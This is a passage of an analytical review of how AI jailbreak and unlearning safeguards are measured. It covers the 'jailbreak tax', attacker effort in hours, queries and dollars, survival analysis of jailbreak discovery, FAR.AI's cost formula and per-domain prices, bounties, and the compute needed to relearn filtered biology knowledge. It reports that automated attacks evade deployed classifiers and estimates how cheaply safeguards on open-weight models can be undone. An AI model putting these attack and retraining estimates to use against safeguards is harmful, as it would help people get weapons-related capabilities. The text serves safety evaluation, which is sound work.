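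A rubric score measures how closely an answer resembles what the unsafeguarded model writes. If that model often makes the same mistake, an answer that repeats it can earn a point. A simple count also gives every detail equal weight, even though only some may be essential to a project.

Two testers can both require "half" and mean different things. In the example above, Sharma and colleagues would pass an answer with 4 points, half of the unsafeguarded model's 8. Timm and colleagues would require 6 points, half of everything on the rubric. They also build their rubrics from the answers of a different model, a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so their scores cannot measure how much of Grok's or Gemini's own ability a jailbreak recovers.

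Anthropic published the average scores from the public challenge. The last column and the totals below follow from its figures.

| Question | Jailbroken answers that passed | Pass mark | Unsafeguarded model | Jailbroken score as a share of unsafeguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 4 | 4.4 | 109% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 4.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 6.2 | 6 | 8.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 5.1 | 5 | 8.6 | 59% |
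| 6 | 6.0 | 4 | 9.6 | 63% |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 8 | 5.0 | 5 | 7.2 | 69% |
| Total | 38.7 | 35 | 55.95 | 69% |

Overall, the jailbroken answers scored about 69% as much as those of the unsafeguarded model. The scoring method affected this figure, so the 31% gap doesn't show how much ability the model loses when jailbroken. The averages include only answers that passed, and the pass marks add up to 63% of the unsafeguarded total, so the overall figure could not have been below 63%. Testers also moved to the next question as soon as they passed, and on six of the eight questions the average is within 0.2 points of the pass mark. With a higher pass mark, the same people might have kept going and obtained better answers. On question 2, the jailbroken answers scored above the unsafeguarded average.

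Anthropic acknowledges that stopping at the pass mark probably explains much of the gap, but still concludes that many jailbreaks reduce quality. A small separate trial supports this conclusion, since novices using one jailbreak planned no better than people with internet search alone.

### The jailbreak tax

To measure lost quality properly, a tester needs questions with known answers and the same model's scores without safeguards. Testers seldom have both for questions about real weapons. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions. They instructed or trained Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 models to refuse biology or mathematics questions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to sound criminal, so the model's own safety training made it refuse most of them. They then applied jailbreaks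 and checked whether the answers were right.

They call the loss the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy of jailbroken answers) / accuracy without safeguards

The second accuracy counts only questions on which the jailbreak obtained an answer. A jailbreak that rarely works therefore has a tax of zero if the few answers it gets are as accurate as the original model's.

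The 70-billion-parameter Llama model normally solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school math problems. The most damaging of the eight jailbreaks had a tax of 91%, so only about 8% of the model's answers were right. Other jailbreaks barely reduced the same model's accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two jailbreaks obtained answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy from any jailbreak was 26%.

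How often a jailbreak obtained an answer was not clearly related to how good the answers were. Harder mathematics did not consistently raise the tax. For most of the jailbreaks, the tax stayed similarly high across models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

The largest jailbreak tax a test can show depends on how easy its questions are to guess. The biology questions had four options each, so blind guessing would score 25%. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 79.2% on them without safeguards, so a jailbreak that wiped out all of its knowledge would show a tax of about 68%. In mathematics, where a guess is rarely right, the same jailbreak would show a tax of nearly 100%.

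### Frontier models in 2026

A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller capability losses. Researchers at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. The researchers tested the models on harmless multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a careful attacker would. They did the same for each model without a jailbreak.

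The average loss fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning effort. The models in between fit the trend, with losses of about 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Opus 4.5, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal and jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, normal and jailbroken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
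| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6%, 39.1% | 39% | 92.4%, 87.3% | 6% |
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2%, 55.1% | 33% | 89.9%, 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT (virology, text only) | 47.9%, 32.7% | 32% | 71.9%, 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7%, 37.5% | 30% | 66.7%, 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA cloning) | 57.6%, 39.7% | 31% | 97.0%, 73.2% | 25% |

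Here too, raw accuracy understates the loss because it includes correct guesses. On WMDP Bio, Haiku 4.5 lost 33% of its accuracy, or 47% after the 25% expected from guessing is subtracted from both scores. The same correction raises the loss for Opus 4.6 only from 2% to 3%, so it does not change the conclusion about the strongest model.

Almost two-thirds of the remaining loss for Opus 4.6 comes from the cloning questions. The average loss on the other four benchmarks is about 3.5%. Raising the reasoning effort lifted the model's normal score on cloning from 75.8% to 97.0% and its jailbroken score from 62.7% to 73.2%. The loss grew from 17% to 25% even though the jailbroken model did better. The jailbroken score matters more to an attacker than the loss, so a developer who reports only that the loss rose could present a more dangerous model as a safer one.

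Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the models' ability to understand the prompt. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the request, and Haiku 4.5 often answered poorly because it could not work out what the question was. Stronger models worked it out more often.

Averaging over 28 jailbreaks also overstates the accuracy loss a skilled attacker would face. Most of the 28 do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, and an attacker would choose one that does. In a test of 25 harmful biology prompts on the three models that have these classifiers, an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past them on 92% to 100% of the prompts. It reduced each model's accuracy by less than 5%, and by 2% on Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. The next best jailbreak got past the classifiers on 84% of the prompts for two of the models and reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%. Some elaborate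 jailbreaks also got past them often, but reduced accuracy by about a third.

Across 135 versions of the attack, Zhu and colleagues found no correlation between evading the classifiers and losing accuracy. This doesn't support the hope a developer might have that optimising an attack harder for evasion makes its answers worse. However, they measured evasion on harmful prompts and accuracy on harmless questions. They assume that a jailbreak reduces the model's accuracy about equally on both, and did not check whether the harmful answers were correct.

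### Why the two results differ

The 91% is the worst result for one jailbreak on one task, while the 7.7% is an average over many jailbreaks and tasks. Nikolić and colleagues also found jailbreaks that barely reduced capability, and Zhu and colleagues found some that still reduced it a great deal.

The two teams also compared different kinds of models. Nikolić and colleagues varied size within one generation. Their two larger Llama models started out almost equally good at the test tasks, scoring 93.9% and 95.1% on the grade-school problems and 79.2% and 82.8% on biology, so comparing them could show little about how greater capability affects the jailbreak tax. The other team's Claude models differ far more in ability, and the best result came from a setting that lets the model reason at length.

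The choice of jailbreaks probably also contributed. In the 2025 tests, the jailbreaks that reduced capability most used another model to rewrite the prompt. Rewriting can distort the question, even though the researchers told the model not to change it. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates instead.

The two papers' different treatment of refusals cannot explain why the 2026 losses were smaller. Nikolić and colleagues left out questions that the jailbroken model refused, but Zhu and colleagues calculated accuracy over every question, so any refusals would have made the 2026 losses look larger.

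The 2026 results are the better guide for current frontier models because they come from testing the same jailbreaks and questions on models of clearly different ability. They cover only one company's models, so it is uncertain how much capability other companies' models lose when jailbroken. The researchers work for Anthropic, but their finding undercuts the company's 2025 argument that degraded answers further reduce the risk from publicly known jailbreaks.

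### What a safety case can still claim

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on quality loss in a safety case unless they have tested the particular model, jailbreak and task. Timm and colleagues overstate this work when they cite it for the claim that the loss disappears as models become more capable. Even the strongest configuration lost a quarter of its accuracy on the cloning questions, and the losses may be larger when a model works through a long task by itself.

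In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 acted as a research agent on 30 biology tasks, using tools and delegating parts of the work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for single questions. Boundary Point Jailbreaking did much worse on these tasks than on single questions, but the researchers attribute this to how they adapted it and expect that a real attacker would do better. Developers should therefore run more tests before subtracting the 40% from a risk estimate.

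Measuring how much capability a model loses under each jailbreak can help a developer decide which to fix first. Anthropic lists a jailbreak's quality and breadth among the factors that determine how the company responds. A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers but lowers the model's accuracy by a third is less urgent than one that lowers it by 2%, if both are equally easy to obtain. This ranking may not hold for the tested model's successor, which could lose much less accuracy under the same jailbreak.

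A developer could also try to show that a jailbreak reduces a model to the level of a weaker one that is safe to release without classifiers. This argument might hold for particular jailbreaks of a model like Haiku 4.5, which lost a third of its accuracy on average. It fails for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. Its average score across the 28 jailbreaks is higher on all five benchmarks than the normal score of Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic already protects with classifiers.

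## Attacker effort in hours, attempts and dollars

Whether a particular person would get through depends on how many times they can try, so an official can't judge this from an attack success rate of 5% alone. Effort is closer to risk, since an official can compare the hours and dollars an attack takes with what an attacker is able and willing to spend. The novice in the safety case of Clymer and colleagues has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. A jailbreak that takes $100 and an afternoon would barely delay this person. They could not afford one that costs $100,000, and one that takes a year of work would probably use up more time than the model's help saves.

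### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. The second took about 40 times as much expert effort to break for biological misuse. Davies gives the times as about 10 minutes for the first model and over seven hours for the second. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

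The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), calls the increase from ten minutes to seven hours a "roughly 40-fold improvement", but the risk did not necessarily fall 40-fold. Somebody with two weeks available can work for seven hours almost as easily as for ten minutes. The extra time stops only attackers who would give up after ten minutes but before seven hours, and AISI's figures don't show how many there are.

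The ten minutes and the seven hours may also measure different kinds of work. AISI's team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so somebody else had done most of the work. If the second model required a new attack, part of the 40-fold increase comes from having to invent a jailbreak instead of reusing one.

The time needed to break a single model also varies with the type of request. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. He calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones.

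AISI's results from 2026 are mostly about cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026), AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including tasks the model carried out over many steps. GPT-5.5 isn't necessarily easier to jailbreak than the model that took seven hours, because the requests were in a different field and AISI may have become faster. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, and AISI could not verify the final version, so the six hours apply only to the version AISI broke.

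The security company Penligent gives a second-hand account of OpenAI's safety report for its next model, GPT-5.6. By this account, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* safety report (2026) also reports that the company used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. This figure measures the developer's effort, and a reader would also need to know how many jailbreaks the search found, and how quickly, to judge how hard the model is to break.

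Adding up hours over many people can also mislead. The roughly 4,720 hours in the study by Sharma and colleagues came from an estimated 183 active testers, or about 26 hours each. People working separately would repeat many of the same early mistakes, whereas one person working for 4,720 hours could build on everything they had learned. In Anthropic's later public challenge, the fastest person to answer all the questions needed about 33 hours. The two systems differed, but an average tester in the first study may have stopped too soon to succeed.

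The total is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues estimated it partly from a survey that paid testers $50 per response, regardless of how many hours they reported. The payments came to almost $3,000, which implies fewer than 60 responses.

### Vulnerabilities per thousand queries

Red teams can also count attempts. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four versions of Anthropic's classifiers. The oldest uses one classifier for the request and another for the answer. The newest, which they call production-grade, starts with a low-compute check on the model's internal activity, and its second stage is a more powerful group of classifiers. For each version, they report how many high-risk vulnerabilities red-teamers found per thousand queries and the mean number of hours it took to find one. They conclude that the production-grade system is the most robust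 of the four.

Cunningham and colleagues divide the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries because the four versions received different amounts of red-teaming. Suppose testers find ten vulnerabilities in one system after 200,000 queries and four in another after 20,000. The second system has fewer known vulnerabilities, but testers found them at four times the rate, 0.2 per thousand queries instead of 0.05. Some people in a bounty programme may use their access for ordinary work, which would inflate the query count and make the system look stronger than it is, so Cunningham and colleagues filter out queries from users who seem to be doing this.

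A rate of 0.05 per thousand means one vulnerability per 20,000 queries. Someone typing 200 queries a day would need 100 days to send that many, while a program could send them in hours unless the developer banned the account first. The effort a given rate implies therefore depends heavily on how far the attacker can automate the search.

### Searches that end without a break

Many searches for a jailbreak end without finding one. A tester who stops after 20 hours without success has shown only that they would have needed more than 20 hours. Statisticians call this a censored result. Leaving it out of the average, or counting it as a break at 20 hours, makes the safeguard look weaker than it is.

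Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, deals with this problem. Suppose five equally skilled testers attack a model. One breaks it after 4 hours and another after 10. A third gives up after 6 hours, and the other two stop after 20 hours without breaking it. The average over the two successes is 7 hours, which leaves out the three testers who failed.

The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, considers at each break only the people who were still trying:

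- At 4 hours, one of five testers succeeds, so the estimated chance that the model survives is 4/5, or 80%.
- At 10 hours, one of the three remaining testers succeeds, so the chance falls to 80% × 2/3, or about 53%.
- Nobody else succeeds by 20 hours, so it stays at 53%.

The estimated chance of a break within 20 hours is therefore about 47%. Plotting this chance against time gives a discovery curve. The mean time to a break is unknown because nobody knows when the last two testers would have succeeded. A restricted mean can still be calculated, since it counts only the time up to a fixed limit. With a 20-hour limit, it is 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.533, or about 14 hours.

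The method assumes that people who quit early were as likely to succeed as those who continued. If the third tester left because they were making no progress, the 47% is too high. This is a serious problem for bounty programmes, where people can leave whenever they like.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies survival analysis to AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. For each of 176 prompts based on 44 harmful tasks, an automated attacker tried up to ten strategies in turn, with up to ten messages in each, and stopped at the first success. The paper measures effort by the number of strategies tried. A prompt for which all ten strategies failed is censored.

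They summarise each discovery curve with a measure called restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD):

RMJD = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(10)

D(s) is the share of prompts broken by the time the attacker has tried s strategies. A higher value means earlier or more frequent breaks. An example with two invented models and a limit of four strategies shows what D(s) adds to a success rate.

| | D(1) | D(2) | D(3) | D(4) | RMJD |
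|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 2.4 |
| Model B | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 1.2 |

The final attack success rate is 60% for both models, but model B takes more effort to jailbreak. Subtracting RMJD from the limit gives the average number of strategies that fail on each prompt, which is 1.6 for model A and 2.8 for model B.

On English prompts, the attacks succeeded about 85% of the time against Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model, and about 29% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5. More than two-thirds of the results for Claude were therefore censored, which made it impossible to calculate an ordinary mean. The models ranked similarly on RMJD and on a separate score for how much of each harmful task they completed. Cutting the limit from ten strategies to five lowered that score by only about 9% on average, so most of the harm appeared within the first five strategies.

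Talokar and colleagues also estimate the hazard, the chance that the next strategy works after all earlier ones have failed. Comparing hazards within each task separates the effect of one factor, such as language, from the task's difficulty. When the attacker wrote to Qwen3-Next in Telugu instead of English, the hazard was between 26% and 56% lower. Against Gemini 3 Flash, Urdu raised it by between 18% and 108%.

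RMJD values are comparable only if the tests have the same limit and use similar strategies. They also describe the effort to get one task done, so an attacker who needs many different tasks done would have to repeat the search for each one unless a strategy that worked on one also worked on the others.

### How FAR.AI calculates a price

Timm and colleagues estimate what it would cost an attacker to find one universal jailbreak by trying random combinations of known techniques. Each combination is a candidate. The attacker tests candidates one after another and stops at the first that proves reliable. The expected cost is approximately a product of four factors:

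expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

The price per attempt is what the developer charges for the text that the model reads and writes. Suppose it is $0.05.

The number of attempts per candidate depends on how the attacker tests. In FAR.AI's model, the attacker first tries each candidate on 8 requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. The attacker then tests each remaining candidate on 95 more requests, for a total of 103. If a share s of candidates passes the first screen, the average is 8 + 95 × s attempts per candidate, which is 17.5 when s = 10%.

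The figure of 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. It is the number of attempts needed to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of correctly accepting the stronger one. FAR.AI's own final test used 72 requests per domain, so the dollar figure describes a hypothetical attacker, with success rates taken from FAR.AI's tests.

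To find how many candidates an attacker needs to try, Timm and colleagues estimate each candidate's chance of passing both stages and add up these chances. If the total for 1,000 candidates is 20, the attacker needs to try about 1,000/20, or 50, to find one that passes.

The last factor raises the cost if the successful candidates resemble each other. The overlap between two candidates is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, excluding techniques common to the whole pool. For m equally good jailbreaks with the same overlap ρ between every pair, the published formula simplifies to 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. For twenty jailbreaks, the factor is 2 if the overlap is about 5% and 20 if they are identical, as if the pool contained only one.

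The invented case then costs $0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $87.50.

The correction for near-duplicates is debatable, because an attacker who draws candidates at random from a pool of 1,000, of which 20 work, will need about 50 draws on average to find a working one, whether or not the 20 are alike. Without the correction, the expected cost would be $43.75. The similarity matters more to the developer, who might block all 20 with one fix.

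An expected cost is an average, so a given attacker may spend more or less than that before succeeding. If every dollar spent has the same chance of producing a jailbreak, the chance of success within a budget B is 1 − e^(−B/C), where C is the expected cost. With C = $87.50, an attacker who stops at $50 succeeds about 44% of the time, and one willing to spend up to $250 succeeds about 94% of the time. This discovery curve in dollars is more useful for a risk estimate than the expected cost alone because attackers have different budgets.

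### Two dollar figures for the same models

In July 2026, FAR.AI's random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Total spending per jailbreak found averaged $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, so the totals were about $3,650 and $5,000. These averages apply to an attacker who is collecting jailbreaks. They don't account for near-duplicates or for an attacker who stops at the first success.

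Timm and colleagues use the four-factor formula to calculate the expected cost to a single attacker in each domain, both for an attacker who screens candidates and for one who runs the full test of 103 on every candidate.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
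| Biological | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

Confusing the two figures leads to errors. The $58 that *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives for Grok 4.5 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. The post describes it as enough to get harmful information in every domain tested, but the search found none for biology. The post also presents cyber as the model's weakest domain, at $24. Its expected cost is $206, the highest of the four domains in which the search found a universal jailbreak.

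The post's claim that prices varied "over a hundredfold" compares $58, an average, with $14,200, a lower bound on expected cost. In terms of expected cost, the $14,200 bound is 69 to 139 times the cost of breaking Grok, depending on the domain, and 24 to 46 times the cost of breaking Gemini. The true gaps could be much larger, since nobody knows what the stronger models would cost to break.

The dollar amounts also depend on how the attacker tests candidates. Skipping the screen makes Grok about five to seven times as expensive to attack and Gemini about six to eleven times, with no change in either model's safeguards. When Timm and colleagues varied the size of the screen and several other settings, Grok was always the cheapest to attack, followed by Gemini, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts. They present the figures as a relative comparison for anyone who lacks their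 tools.

### What "more than $14,200" means

Random search found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the formula would divide by a number close to zero. Timm and colleagues instead use the rule of three to assume about 3 working candidates per 1,000, the highest rate consistent with finding none. At that rate, an attacker has to try about 334 candidates on average to find one that works, and the published cost is "more than $14,200".

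This is a censored result for random search through one pool of fixed attacks. The pool contains no adaptive attacks, so GPT-5.6 Sol's result is consistent with AISI's report that it succeeded against pre-release versions of GPT-5.6 within hours.

The bound is the same for every model and domain in which the search found nothing, although the formula uses each model's own price per attempt. It is also the same with and without screening, although an attacker who screens may pay for only 8 attempts on a failed candidate instead of 103. Timm and colleagues do not explain this. The bound would be the same in every case if they used a common price of about $0.41 per attempt and counted all 103 attempts for every candidate, since 334 × 103 × $0.413 is about $14,200.

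Grok's actual price seems to have been much lower. FAR.AI spent about $3,650 on its random search, which took at least 40,000 attempts, so each attempt cost about nine cents at most. At that rate, the bound for Grok in biology would be about $3,100 with the full test, and only about $240 if nearly every candidate failed the screen. These are rough reconstructions, but they suggest that "more than $14,200" means "none found among 1,000 random candidates" and is not a price FAR.AI measured for each model.

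Even if the bound is correct, it applies to the average cost over many attackers. Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, but a lucky attacker could succeed on the first candidate. If the expected cost were exactly $14,200, a novice with $30,000 to spend would succeed about 88% of the time. The real cost may be far higher, and the pool may contain no working jailbreak, but the bound alone does not rule out that the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case could afford to jailbreak these models.

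### Bounties as prices

A bounty sets the dollar price of a jailbreak directly, without a formula. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks of its classifiers. It calculated that the top payment equals $520 an hour if a skilled red-teamer needs about 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak.

That rate assumes success. Someone who expects to succeed one time in ten would expect to earn $52 an hour for the same 50 hours, and might prefer other work. A developer that pays a bounty learns that at least one capable person was willing to do the work for that chance of payment. An attacker may not be able to buy the jailbreak for the same sum, because many researchers would refuse to sell to them. Other attackers may be willing to work for months without payment.

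An unclaimed $26,000 bounty doesn't show that a jailbreak costs more than $26,000 to find. Perhaps few skilled people tried, or those who tried gave up early. Somebody may also have found one and kept it, or sold it elsewhere. The result is censored at an unknown level of effort, so it gives no lower bound. An unclaimed bounty is much more informative if the developer also records how hard people tried, in hours as Sharma and colleagues did or in queries as Cunningham and colleagues did.

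### From the tester's effort to the attacker's

Each of these figures reflects a particular tester's effort, and an attacker may be more or less skilled. In FAR.AI's tests on Grok 4.5, 77% of the combinations its expert chose were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. An expert would therefore probably need only one or two candidates for Grok, and the cost of random search overstates what they would pay. For a beginner, AISI's hours are probably too low, since its specialists had been doing this work for two years.

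Testers also rarely count the cost of tools they already have. FAR.AI's prices leave out the labour of building its toolkit and choosing the techniques. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, one hour of preparation would cost about as much as the expected bill for a chemical weapons jailbreak on Grok. The formula also omits the cost of replacing banned accounts, although the attacker in the invented case would send about 875 harmful requests before finding anything.

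New tools can reduce attacker effort even when the safeguards stay the same. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that got past Anthropic's classifiers in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. A model that took seven hours to break before such a tool existed might take much less time afterwards. A developer who relies on an effort figure therefore has to date it and repeat the test as attack methods improve.

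AISI's times and FAR.AI's prices cover only the effort of finding a jailbreak. They leave out the work of adapting it to each further question, which can soon add up to more than the effort of finding it. Someone who gets a working jailbreak from somebody else spends almost no time or money finding it.

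## The compute and data needed to relearn removed knowledge

When a developer has removed knowledge from a model, the attacker's effort goes into making the model relearn it, which takes compute, training data and the skill to use both. Researchers have measured this effort mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can train and developers cannot recall after release.

A filtered model was never trained on the hazardous documents, whereas unlearning is applied to a model that was. One simple unlearning method, gradient ascent, trains the model to get worse at predicting hazardous text. Another, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards a random pattern and is designed to leave its activity on other text unchanged.

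### Recovery time

To find out how long a removal lasts, researchers train the model on the missing material, or on a harmless substitute, and test it at intervals. Training proceeds in updates. In each update the model processes a batch of text, and an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the model's parameters slightly to improve its predictions. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the text, so a lower loss is better. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define recovery time as the first update at which a stated attack brings the loss down to a stated level:

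recovery time = smallest t for which L(t) ≤ ε

Here L(t) is the expected loss after t updates and ε is the chosen threshold. Researchers can also base the threshold on test accuracy, for example by recording the first update at which the model answers 60% of the questions correctly.

A recovery time means little unless the researchers also state:

- the training data, including how closely they resemble the test;
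- the optimiser and the step size, which sets how far each update moves the parameters;
- the amount of text in each update;
- which parameters the attacker trains, since some attacks change all of them and others only a small added set;
- the score that counts as recovery.

Step size alone can greatly change the number of updates needed to relearn removed knowledge. In one experiment, Rosati and colleagues made several versions of a small news classifier that gave identical outputs and retained no information about the correct categories. When all were trained with the same step size, one version reached 70% accuracy after a median of one update, another took 306, and a third had not reached it when the test ended at 500. A suitably larger step size would have made the slow versions learn exactly as fast as the fast one, so the figure of 306 depends more on the attacker's settings than on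 the safeguard.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the model also stays useful for ordinary tasks, because an attacker gains little from a model that has memorised some hazardous text but lost its other abilities.

A safety case needs the shortest recovery time over all attacks a real attacker could mount. If one attack succeeds after 500 updates, the safeguard lasts at most 500 updates. When an attack has not succeeded after 10,000 updates, its recovery time is censored (known only to exceed 10,000), and a better attack might succeed sooner.

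### Hidden and absent knowledge

A model that fails a test may still have the knowledge but not express it. Training can then bring out that knowledge much faster than it could teach the same facts to a model that never had them. A developer who sees only the low test score can't tell which kind of model they have.

In 2024, Deeb and Roger proposed a way to distinguish recovering facts that an unlearned model still holds from teaching it new ones. They divided a body of facts into two sets, chosen so that knowing one set does not help anyone guess the other, then trained the unlearned model on one set and tested it on the other. Suppose the model scores 25% on both sets before the attack, the same as guessing. If training on one set raises the score on the other to 70%, the model probably still held those facts, because the attacker never supplied them. If only the score on the trained set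 improves, the attacker has taught the model something new. The test needs a control, since a model can also improve on the second set by learning how to answer that type of question.

Another check is to train the model on unrelated text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia articles to compare filtered models with models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text. Training on the articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but did not improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. Circuit breaking had evidently hidden knowledge that filtering had largely prevented the models from learning.

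Researchers can also compare the unlearned model with one that never saw the material, as Google DeepMind's standard for removal requires. Rosati and colleagues made this comparison with a very small language model. After unlearning, the model took an average of 252 updates to relearn the removed news categories. A version they had never trained on the news task took only 75, and a model with random parameters had not learned the categories after 1,000.

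The unlearning worked better by that comparison than never teaching the material, but the never-trained version was a poor match because it was also far worse at the categories the unlearned model was supposed to keep (34% against 96%). When the researchers rearranged one unlearned model's parameters without changing its outputs, its recovery time fell from 280 updates to 25. Slow recovery in one test is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

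A model can also quickly learn facts it never knew. Li and colleagues applied unlearning methods to a model that had never learned certain facts about 20 authors, then trained it on those facts. The score for how much of the facts they could extract rose from 0.032 to 0.257 with RMU and from 0.112 to 0.326 with another method, NPO. The RMU model had the lower score at release but gained slightly more from the training, so the release score did not indicate how readily the model would learn the facts.

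### Deep Ignorance

The main evidence that models trained on filtered data resist relearning comes from O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They used a list of 6,178 technical terms to flag documents about biology that could be misused. The strong version of their filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. In a weaker version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase, and about 5% of that phase's documents were removed. Even the most compute-intensive filtering set-up added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

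WMDP-Bio is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On the questions that other models could not guess, the unfiltered model answered 43.0% correctly and the strongly filtered model 35.4%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about 42% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. In a harder format that does not show the options together, the filtered model fell to chance, at 24.4%, compared with 36.3% for the unfiltered one. The filtered model's average score on four general tests dropped by only half a point. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar partial effect, in which filtering cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to chance.

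O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on 24,453 scientific papers related to the WMDP-Bio questions. Each attack made two passes through the papers, totaling 10,000 updates and 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times, training all the parameters in two runs and a small added set in the other two. They report that the filtered models resisted relearning throughout and outlasted safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten. Attackers had consistently undone those safeguards within several hundred updates.

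AISI describes filtering as over ten times more effective at resisting such attacks. This factor measures how much more training the safeguards withstood. It does not measure how much less likely misuse becomes. O'Brien and colleagues' attack was longer than earlier ones, but less than ten times as long. Among the earlier studies they list, the longest attack ran for 3,000 updates with one example in each, and the largest processed at most 64,000 examples, compared with 160,000 in theirs.

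The 10,000 updates are the length of the attack, not a recovery time, so the result is closer to a censored one. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that the safeguard had held until then against the attacks they tried. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, instead read the 10,000 updates as the training needed to recover the lost performance, which would mean that the safeguard fails by that point.

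An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both trained the model and supplied the passage. The researchers point out that a person who can find such passages can also read them without the model, so the model may add little.

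### What 300 million tokens cost

A common estimate of the computation for training is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For 6.9 billion parameters and 300 million tokens, this gives 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸), or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single modern accelerator, a chip used to train models, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and would then finish in about 31,000 seconds, or roughly nine hours. At $5 an hour, the attack would cost less than $50.

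Maiwald and colleagues reach a similar figure from the running time in *Deep Ignorance*, which was 17 hours on two accelerators. They take this as the total for all four runs and estimate about $50 for a run that trains every parameter. If each run took 17 hours, one would cost about $170. An attacker might need several tries to find settings that work, but ten runs at that price would cost $1,700, about 6% of the $30,000 available to the novice in the safety case of Clymer and colleagues.

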